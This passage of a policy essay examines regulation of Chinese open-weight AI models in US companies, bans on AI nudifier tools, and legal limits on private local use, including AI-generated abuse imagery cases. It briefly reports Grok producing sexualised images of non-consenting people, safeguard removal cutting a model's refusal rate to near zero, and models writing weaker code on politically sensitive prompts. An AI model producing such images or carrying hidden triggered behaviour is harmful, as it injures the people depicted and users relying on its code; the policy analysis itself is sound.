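The chairmen conclude that the use of Chinese weights is widespread, though hard to track. They call the cases of the three companies illustrative, and three cases alone can't establish widespread use. They also cite download figures. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model once and run it many times, while another may download it again whenever a server restarts.

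eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* relies on data from a marketplace where developers pay to use many different models. These figures measure actual use, but they leave out companies that run the weights on their own servers. The evidence establishes that large American companies rely on Chinese models for everyday work, but nobody knows how many do.

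The report makes twelve recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and other components inside a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. They would bar these models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. DoorDash could still use Qwen to run its delivery business under these proposals.

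### Finding a renamed model

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

Removing Huawei equipment from mobile networks was slow, but officials knew what to look for. Each radio is mounted on a mast and has a serial number, and the carrier that bought it has an invoice. Once a technician takes the radio down, it is no longer part of the network.

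A model is a set of files that anyone can copy and rename. Suppose a Californian start-up downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it on customer conversations and calls the result HelpDesk-7. It sells HelpDesk-7 to a software company, which builds it into a program for an electricity company. The electricity company's records list an American supplier, that supplier's records list another, and neither set of records mentions Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

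An inspector who can get HelpDesk-7's files can usually recognise Qwen in them, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and changes them only a little. In low-rank adaptation, a common and cheap method, the start-up keeps each large table of weights *W* and adds a small correction:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The inspector subtracts the published Qwen weights from those of HelpDesk-7. If the difference is tiny or has this simple structure, HelpDesk-7 almost certainly comes from Qwen, because two models trained separately would not match number by number.

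Customers who see only HelpDesk-7's answers have a harder task. They can ask both models unusual questions and compare the replies, but further training changes how a model answers, and the start-up can train HelpDesk-7 to give a false name.

Even the inspector with the files may be unable to detect distillation. If the start-up trains an American model on Qwen's answers, the new weights need not resemble Qwen's.

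Schnapper-Casteras's question about which models a ban would cover already applies to existing models. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. A month later the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors.

A bill of materials avoids much of this detective work if suppliers fill it in honestly. But each company can pass on only what it knows. If a model goes through four suppliers and each has a 90% chance of correctly recording its origin, the final customer gets the right information in only

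0.9^4 ≈ 66%

of cases. The disclosure plan has the same weakness, because Airbnb can report the models it chose itself but may not know what is inside software that it buys. Officials could improve the odds by checking the files at companies that host models for others. Airbnb's copies of Qwen run at outside providers, so such a check could find them. It would miss a company that runs a renamed model on its own servers.

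Replacing a model may be easier than finding it. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. Unlike Huawei's equipment, a model can be replaced without physical work on masts. The comparison with Huawei therefore exaggerates the disadvantage of waiting for companies like DoorDash, though perhaps not for an electricity company that has to test every change to its control systems.

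### The case against restrictions

Start-ups and large technology firms wrote to the White House in the summer of 2026 to argue against restrictions. Much of the argument depends on price. *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, told investors that open models cost the company less than 8% of what comparable closed ones would. One of Pinterest's models is a fine-tuned Qwen. At that ratio, a start-up that spends $100,000 a year on open models would pay more than $1.25 million for closed ones.

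American open-weight models exist, including Nvidia's Nemotron, but the best of them came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted by Quartz (2026), the two chairmen acknowledge that Chinese weights can offer companies lower costs, more customisation and a way to avoid relying on a few closed providers.

Opponents also doubt that restrictions would work. Kristy Loke, a fellow at MATS Research, told Bloomberg that the situation is very different from the ban on Huawei's 5G equipment. eWeek explains that customs officers cannot stop a download at a port, and that start-ups have spent months writing code and prompts around particular Chinese models. DoorDash's evidence suggests that this reliance on particular models is less of a problem for a large company with many engineers.

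Companies that save money with Chinese weights naturally oppose limits on them, but their savings don't account for any harm to national security. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to neglect security whenever a product is cheaper. He has a point about incentives, because if thousands of companies choose Qwen, the United States may come to depend on Alibaba even though each company made a sensible decision.

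The low prices also may not last. The committees believe that Chinese developers can afford them because of state support and because they copied abilities from American models. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Both sides could therefore support cheaper American models. The chairmen want the government to use American open-weight developers' products and give those developers access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A ban that took effect before good alternatives existed would hurt small companies most, because they can least afford the closed services.

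### Privacy, dependence and misuse

Supporters of restrictions want to protect Americans' data, avoid dependence on China and prevent criminals from misusing powerful models. A ban on companies' use of Chinese weights serves some of these aims better than others.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models does very little for privacy. DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but Qwen running on an American server does not have to, and the committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces this risk. Some companies choose open weights to protect their privacy. A July article in Fortune (2026) describes businesses that run Chinese models locally so that their data never leave the building, although the hardware may cost around $30,000. If a ban drove these businesses to a closed service, they would have to send their data to another company.

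A ban does more to reduce dependence, but an American company that has downloaded Kimi depends on China mainly for the next version. If Beijing stopped new releases, the company could keep using its old model while it looked for another. This dependence gives China much less leverage than a hosted service would, and it hardly justifies a ban on using Qwen for restaurant deliveries.

The argument is stronger for critical infrastructure, where replacement is slow and a hidden fault could do great damage. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An electricity company cannot rule out such behaviour by inspecting the weights, and ordinary tests might not include the prompts that trigger it. Keeping Chinese models out of its control systems would reduce the risk at a modest cost. Officials would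 still have to identify products like HelpDesk-7, which has an American name but may have inherited the fault.

CNAS (2026), a report from another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes the risks of Chinese systems spreading abroad from those of the Chinese state using AI itself. American rules on use cannot reduce the Chinese state's own use. The committees found that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and the Chinese army will have access to that model regardless of which models Americans use.

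A ban on companies' use also does almost nothing about crime. The committees report that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Someone who does that to break into computers will not obey a procurement rule. The chairmen cite a series of attacks on South Korean banks by someone using a DeepSeek model as a warning, but barring DoorDash from using Qwen would not have protected those banks. Their recommendations to share threat information and strengthen defences are more relevant, because a bank that has repaired a flaw is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

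## Bans on AI tools that make fake nude images

A government can ban a use of AI without finding out where the model came from, so the ban is easier to apply to foreign weights than the American proposals on Chinese models. Nudifiers, which turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude, are an easy test of such a ban because few people defend them and several governments have passed laws against them.

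### How the trade works

*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes how a new customer of a nudifier site only has to enter an email address and upload a portrait to get the first few images free. An image model replaces the clothed part of the photo with a realistic naked body and leaves the face unchanged. People also use this technique, called inpainting, for harmless edits such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo.

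The operators don't need to train their own models. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of these sites in 2024, alleging that they adapt open-source models. According to KQED, he noted in the complaint that a developer may add safeguards to new releases, but earlier releases and versions trained on pornography stay in circulation. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that at least two large sites send photos to a model they label as Alibaba's Qwen.

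Low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to a model's weights using little computing power, also makes it easy to target one person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) explains that somebody can train such a correction on a few photos with a home computer and share it as a separate file. The paper cites a study that found 35,000 of these files on public model-hosting sites, all capable of generating non-consensual images of individuals.

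Most customers use a website, an app or a chat bot, so they never handle a model themselves. The operators of these services depend on ordinary technology companies. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 nudifier sites and found that 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account. Operators also need payment firms and advertising. Mantzarlis found advertisements on Meta's services for the platform behind one of the sites. *WIRED* counted at least 50 nudifier bots on the messaging service Telegram in October 2024, with more than four million monthly users between them.

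Many victims are now people the tool's user knows. Mai and colleagues cite research on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

### The person, the operator and the platform

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. It does not criminalise making or keeping one, though some states do. In England and Wales, sharing such an image or threatening to share it is an offence under amendments made in 2023, and a 2025 law added an offence of creating one.

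These laws can work against someone who sends a fake nude around a school or workplace, because recipients often know who sent it. But punishing users leaves the tool available to others. In southern Spain, a juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation for making fake nudes of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool they used was still easy to find online. Victims can rarely sue the tool's operator, because the images carry no marks that link them to a site, as San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the Los Angeles Times.

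Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to create or supply an image generator intended for making fake nude images. Texas bans systems whose sole purpose is to make unlawful sexual deepfakes. Proving intent is easy when a site advertises that it undresses women, but much harder when police seize a computer that contains a general image model and no record of how its owner used it. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions under such laws in Britain or the United States.

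Minnesota instead prohibits the owner of a website or program from letting users make fake nude images of an identifiable person, whatever the product's stated purpose. This covers tools that a test of intent would miss. In one study cited by Mai and colleagues, researchers were able to put a face on a nude image using 70% of 155 face-swapping services. But the law could also cover general photo editors. Minnesota exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so somebody has to decide how much skill counts as substantial.

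Platforms have duties too. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required them to remove a reported image within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search engines to take proportionate measures against such images. The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removal (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026).

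| | Person who makes an image | Person who shares it | Operator of the tool | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime in some states only | Federal crime | Banned in some states only | Removal within 48 hours |
| England and Wales | Crime | Crime | Crime if the tool is intended for this | Duty to limit and remove images |
| EU | AI Act covers professional use only; national criminal law may cover the rest | National criminal law; a 2024 directive requires offences by June 2027 | Banned by the AI Act since December 2, 2026 | Duty to act on reports, with no fixed deadline |

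Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes, but found manipulated images online for only eight, all women. They also found pages about 22 members on "gateway" sites, which placed a link to a nudifier next to the member's biography or portrait. Removing finished images would not affect these pages. The strictest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often outside Europe.

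### The EU's ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some practices outright, including social scoring, AI that manipulates people into significant harm, and the collection of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaching the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems.

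Nudifiers were not on the Act's original list of banned practices or in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the Act. Cuatrecasas reports that the member states' governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the Parliament included its own version. The amending regulation that postponed the duties for hiring tools also introduced the ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the ban aims at real harms, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that lawmakers rushed it and bypassed the Act's own procedure for reviewing Article 5.

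The new point (ba) in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits selling, supplying or using AI systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts". The ban also covers material showing such a person in sexually explicit activities. It does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate point covers child abuse material.

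A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images. It also breaks the rule if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification of the system, and the provider has no adequate safeguards to prevent them or to correct reported misuse. The ban can therefore cover general image generators and chatbots, though their providers can comply by blocking these images.

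Many nudifier sites ask the customer to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has agreed, which is unlikely to satisfy the EU rule. According to the regulation's preamble, a tool intended for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a box ticked by someone else is not evidence of that consent.

Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that the EU ban would apply to users who deliberately create fake nude images. But the AI Act's duties on users exclude purely personal, non-professional activity, so punishing a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for national criminal law.

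Lawmakers also had to decide what to expect of developers who publish weights. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) strongly supported the ban because earlier EU law mainly dealt with the spread of images on platforms. But the group also warned, Köver reports, that holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse could stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. The final text calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how a developer distributes its system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. According to Köver, anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system.

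The text does not settle whether adding a ready-made correction file to an image model counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the developer of the original model is probably safe, even though a user may be able to add the file in a few minutes. Otherwise, a developer who publishes an image model may need safeguards that still work after users add such files. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

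The fines deter small operators less than the headline figure suggests. A small company risks only the lower of the two amounts. For a site with annual turnover of €2 million, that is 7% of turnover, or €140,000, which is less than four weeks' revenue. An operator certain to pay the maximum once a year might still find it worthwhile to continue. An order cutting off the site's hosting or payment processing would do much more damage.

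### The San Francisco lawsuit

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites in August 2024. The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn* reports that the sites received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The operators were based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere, and many hid their identities. Chiu's office found some of them by contacting their service providers, such as payment companies, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

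In June 2025 one defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on operating such sites, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Chiu said that by February 2026 eight defendants had received the court papers, two had settled and the city expected default judgments against at least three others. He also said that 11 of the original 16 sites had closed, "at least in California".

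Closing 11 of 16 sites is a good result for one city's lawyers, who had no power over the models. But it took about eighteen months, and a default judgment against a company abroad may be as hard to collect as an EU fine against Moonshot. Some of the sites may also have closed only locally, since an operator can obey an American court by blocking Californian visitors and keep serving everyone else.

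### Grok

The largest known case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photos that others had posted, and Grok often published the result as a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children.

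Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on January 26 under the Digital Services Act. California's attorney general also opened an investigation. In February, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint statement reminding AI companies of their legal duties, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

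On January 9, X limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests, even though they had told it in many cases that the person did not consent.

Still, regulators had leverage over xAI that they lack over an anonymous site, because the company has offices, revenue and a reputation, and it hosts Grok itself. If xAI had published the image model's weights, a government could have made X switch off the feature, but nudifier sites could have kept using their own copies.

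### The first day of the EU ban

Indicator checked the ten most-visited nudifier sites on the morning of December 2, 2026, and nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The only one that appeared to have closed was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), so an EU government could act against it. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU.

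The reporters also tested ten sites with realistic pictures of people who do not exist, to avoid using a real person's photo. None of the sites rejected the pictures because of their content. Eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free. The new law protects only identifiable real people, so this does not prove that the sites broke it, but nothing in the test suggests that they check whether a picture shows a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process photos or legal protection for tests that use photos donated by volunteers. Britain has created a legal defence for approved testers, but it is not yet in operation.

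A check on the ban's first day is too early to judge it, although operators had known about it since July. National authorities and the AI Office are responsible for enforcement, and some are not ready. Green members of the European Parliament complained in a statement that Austria had not named an authority (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI Office was five months old. Germany's Federal Network Agency is better prepared, with more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver, but these staff must also supervise everything else the Act assigns to the agency.

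The European Commission began with intermediaries. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it announced formal questions to Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. These companies have large European businesses to protect, so they can't ignore the Commission as easily as an offshore site can. Shultz and colleagues want legal duties for hosts, payment firms and domain registrars as well, and want search engines to stop listing a domain once authorities have seized it.

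### Reduction or displacement

Closing a service does not remove its model from circulation. In June 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an early program for making fake nude images, withdrew it within days of it becoming notorious, but copies still spread. The security company Sensity later found a Telegram bot, apparently built on DeepNude's code, that had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by July 2020.

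Operators can also come back. After *WIRED* asked Telegram about the nudifier bots in 2024, Telegram deleted them, and some of their makers promised replacements the next day. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudifier in June 2025 because it kept buying advertisements through new accounts after Meta removed the old ones. But MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 when a company it depended on withdrew its service, and said it would not return. These cases don't show how often operators come back.

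Large nudifier sites were still attracting a similar audience after two years of lawsuits and new laws. The 16 sites in San Francisco's lawsuit received about 33 million visits a month in early 2024, and the ten largest sites received 38 million in October 2026. The two groups contain different sites, so the figures do not measure growth in the whole market. Visits might have risen much further without the lawsuits and laws, since image models became better and cheaper over the same period.

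To separate a reduction from displacement, researchers would have to follow the users as well as the closed sites. The share of lost visits that moved elsewhere is

*D* = (rise in visits to other nudifiers) / (fall in visits to the closed ones)

Suppose monthly visits from the EU to the ten sites fall from 6.3 million to 3 million, while EU visits to smaller and newer sites rise by 1.1 million. Then *D* is one third, and the ban has reduced EU visits by 2.2 million a month. If visits from outside the EU stay at about 32 million, the ban is more likely to explain the fall than a general loss of interest. San Francisco's closures allow a similar comparison between California and other states when an operator has blocked only Californians.

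Web traffic alone would not be enough. Europeans who use a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, may appear to be in another country, and website visits do not include the use of Telegram bots. Researchers would also need counts of bot users and of downloads of the models and correction files, as well as regular surveys asking people whether anyone has made such an image of them. If visits fell but the number of victims stayed the same, users would probably have moved to tools that nobody was counting, including models on their own computers.

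Defenders argue that the bans can work even if every determined user finds another tool. They say most people who try a nudifier do so because an advertisement or search result shows it to them and using it takes a minute. Few of the Spanish pupils would have installed an image model, found a suitable correction file and learned to use both. Mai and colleagues cite criminology research suggesting that crime can fall when offending takes more effort. If, for example, nine in ten users were casual and 80% of those gave up, use would fall by 72% even if every determined user continued. Each casual user may target a classmate or colleague, so this would spare many people.

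Research on film piracy partly supports this argument. The economist Brett Danaher and his colleagues studied court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly moved to other piracy sites. When providers blocked 19 sites in 2013, affected users turned more to paid legal services. Acting against one nudifier at a time may therefore achieve little, while simultaneous pressure on the hosts, search engines and payment firms that many nudifiers share could reduce use. The comparison is imperfect because a film pirate can buy the same film legally, whereas no lawful service sells what a nudifier's customers want.

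If a site gives away the first image, payment firms can't prevent a user from making it. But they can make free images unaffordable for the operator by refusing to process the site's payments, because the operator recovers the cost of computing from customers who buy more. App stores and search engines can act sooner, before a casual user finds the site.

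## Private use on a home computer

Pressure on app stores and search engines does not stop a person from using a model that is already on a home computer. Private local use, which means running a model on one's own hardware without going through a company, is the hardest use for a government to regulate, even where it has the right to do so.

Suppose a man in Lyon downloads an open-weight image model and disconnects his computer from the internet. The download site may know who he is, since developers often ask users for contact details and agreement to rules of use. Mai and colleagues point out that such steps can record who obtains a model but can't control what he does with it. Many other people will have downloaded the same file for ordinary reasons, so the record gives the police no grounds for suspicion. His prompts and images exist only on his disk. If he makes a fake nude of a neighbour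 and shows it to nobody, she never finds out, and if the person in the image is invented, there is nobody to complain.

When someone uses a model illegally on a home computer, the chance that somebody notices is close to zero, so even a very long prison sentence adds little to the expected penalty in the deterrence formula. Most private use is harmless. People run models at home to draft letters or to summarise medical records that they don't want to send to a company. A government looking for the rare crime would have to look through the harmless use too.

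### Why the AI Act excludes it

The EU's AI Act exempts private users from deployers' obligations in two places. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity".

The exclusion for private use depends on what a person uses the model for, not where they run it. A freelance recruiter who ranks job applicants on her home computer is a deployer, but she isn't one when she uses the same model to pick her Sunday football team. The exclusion covers only deployers, so a hobbyist who builds an AI system at home and offers it to the public under his own name can still have the duties of a provider.

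The AI Act's exception for private use was deliberate, and it was already in the Commission's first proposal in 2021. The Act borrows its structure from EU product safety law, which mostly regulates the businesses that make and sell a product. Many of a deployer's duties, such as keeping logs for six months or appointing a competent person to oversee the system, would be absurd in a household. EU data protection law makes a similar exception for "purely personal or household activity". Without the AI Act's exception, market inspectors would need to enter people's homes, where the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life.

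The Act's new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material therefore doesn't cover someone who uses one at home for themselves. That leaves national criminal law, which may not cover them either. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse let member states exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, if the person used no material showing a real child and there was no risk of the images spreading.

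### United States v. Anderegg

Child sexual abuse material is the best test of how far criminal law can reach into the home, because many countries punish people merely for having it. American courts have allowed this only within limits. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish someone for possessing obscene material in his own home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish home possession of abuse images of real children, because the purpose was to protect the children and shrink the market, not to control the owner's thoughts.

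Congress then banned realistic computer-generated images as well, but the Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that nobody had abused a child to make the images. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers synthetic images only if they are obscene. Obscenity is judged by community standards, offensiveness and lack of serious value, which no software can determine from the image alone.

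The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, tested this law. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), which reproduces the appeal court's opinion, gives the government's account. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, for sending a minor's account what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. The user had said in messages that he made them with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices with a warrant. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many depicting abuse, according to a court filing cited by The Independent.

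Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen. They concede that none of the images in the charges shows a real child. In 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge because of *Stanley* and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld his decision.

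The government had argued that such images can help an abuser groom children, that they normalise abuse, and that investigators struggle to tell them from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had already rejected these arguments in 2002. They expressed concern about how well the old distinctions fit current technology but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. One judge wrote separately that new guidance would help courts, as Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports.

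The argument that real and synthetic images are hard to tell apart has become stronger since 2002. The Court supposed then that indistinguishable synthetic images would drive real ones off the market, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a legal substitute was available. Image models now make such substitutes cheaply, yet some offenders use the models to depict real children they know. Proving that a photorealistic image shows an actual child is also harder for prosecutors than it was in 2002.

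However, the ruling covers only home possession of images that depict no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not decide the question of altered photos of real children, noting that these harm the child in the picture. The Seventh Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The other charges against Anderegg are still pending, according to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*. They include production, although the government says that he made the images on his own laptop. An American might therefore go to prison for making images at home that he has a right to keep there, and this appeal did not have to resolve that conflict.

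The lost charge matters less for enforcement than how Meta came across Anderegg. According to the government, he sent images to a stranger over a monitored service and described his method. If he had kept them on his laptop, nobody would have had grounds to ask for a warrant. A government win on appeal would have added a charge against someone already caught, but it would not have helped the police find other offenders.

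### The British offence of possessing a model

Britain punishes more private conduct. In England and Wales it is a crime to make or possess an abuse image of a child, including a drawing or animation, whether or not the child exists. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also applies to the model itself.

A person commits the new offence by making or adapting "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or by possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Someone accused of possession has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable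 time.

This offence may not yet be in force. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but its commencement section lets a minister choose when most provisions begin. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, reports that only some of these began on June 29. In late August the official legislation website still marked the image-generator offence as prospective, meaning not in force.

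A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says ministers wanted the law because offenders were adapting ordinary image models to generate child sexual abuse images and selling the adapted models to one another. The images were illegal, but the models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, found a page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

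Prosecutors could have tried to use the existing laws on images, since official guidance in both Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as an image. Mai and colleagues doubt that this works for weights, because a model learns general patterns from its training data, whereas a zip file stores particular pictures that can be extracted exactly. They cite a study in which researchers looked for 350,000 of the most duplicated training images in an image model and recovered near copies of only 109. Under a separate offence, prosecutors need not show that the weights contain any picture.

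The offence is having particular weights, so a person can commit it without ever running the model. This differs from use-based regulation as it is usually defined. The law places no duty on whoever published the original model, and the factsheet states that it will not criminalise AI developers. Stable Diffusion and image models from China remain legal in Britain.

Supporters of use-based regulation can probably accept this exception. A model adapted to produce child abuse images has almost no lawful use apart from testing, which the Act lets ministers permit. The same approach would work badly for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, because banks and hospitals, like criminals, want to find those flaws.

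The offence also gives the authorities some power over distribution. It applies to British nationals and companies that supply such a model from abroad, but not to foreigners who do so. A site that unknowingly hosts the files commits no offence if it removes them promptly once it learns what they are. A site that keeps them online after receiving a report therefore risks committing the offence.

### How offenders come to light

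Operation Cumberland, one of the first large police operations against AI-generated abuse material, began with a man whom Danish police arrested in November 2024 for running an online platform that distributed images he had allegedly made using AI. heise online's *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn* reports that users anywhere in the world could get a password for a symbolic payment. On February 26, 2025, police in several countries arrested suspected users at the same time. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* gives the totals at that point as 273 suspects, 25 arrests, 33 house searches and 173 seized devices.

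Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated the operation and passed leads to national forces. One lead resulted in an arrest in Banja Luka, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. BBC News' *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported that Europol found the work "exceptionally challenging" because national laws on AI-generated child abuse material were lacking. The images were entirely synthetic, so conduct punishable by prison in one country might have been legal in another. At the time of the announcement, police had arrested fewer than one in ten of the people they had identified, although more arrests were expected.

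The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material online is growing. In *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose to 3,443, a reported increase of 26,385%, which implies that the charity had found only 13 the year before. In October 2026 the IWF said it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, and urged the EU to act.

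Children sometimes discover fake sexual images of themselves, usually because somebody has shared them or used them as a threat. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

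None of these figures measures private use. The IWF counts material that somebody has put online, so its count excludes images that people make and keep at home. Nobody appears to have published the share of known offenders whom the police found because they shared something. Everyone in the Anderegg and Cumberland cases was found that way, Anderegg through a message and the Cumberland suspects through a distribution platform.

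This doesn't mean that most offenders share. Let *q* be the fraction of offenders who share material, and suppose a sharer is *k* times as likely to be caught as someone who doesn't. The fraction of known cases that involve sharing is then

*qk* / (*qk* + 1 − *q*)

If nine in ten offenders only used a model in private and one in ten also shared, but sharing made detection a hundred times as likely, sharers would make up about 92% (10 / 10.9) of the offenders police detected.

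Storing files with a company falls between sharing them and using them purely in private. Many companies use hash matching, which reduces each file to a short string of characters and compares it with the strings of known abuse images. Microsoft and Google both do this, as a federal court described in *United States of America v. Peter Braun*. Dropbox reported a customer, Adam Blocker, for files in his account, and he argued that the company had searched them unlawfully. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026), the Seventh Circuit answered that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, doesn't cover a search by a private company, and that Blocker had accepted terms that allowed it.

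When someone runs a model on a home computer, no company is there to detect and report abuse material. The police need a warrant to search the computer, and the evidence for one usually has to come from something the owner did outside the home. Governments are meanwhile requiring more of companies. New British rules require certain platforms to report the abuse material they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*, and IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom is extending hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. These measures will catch more people who upload abuse material, but they may also persuade careful offenders to keep everything at home.

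### What a seized device can prove

Even when the police have the computer, they may be unable to prove what its owner did with a model. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the problems with proving this in England and Wales and in the United States.

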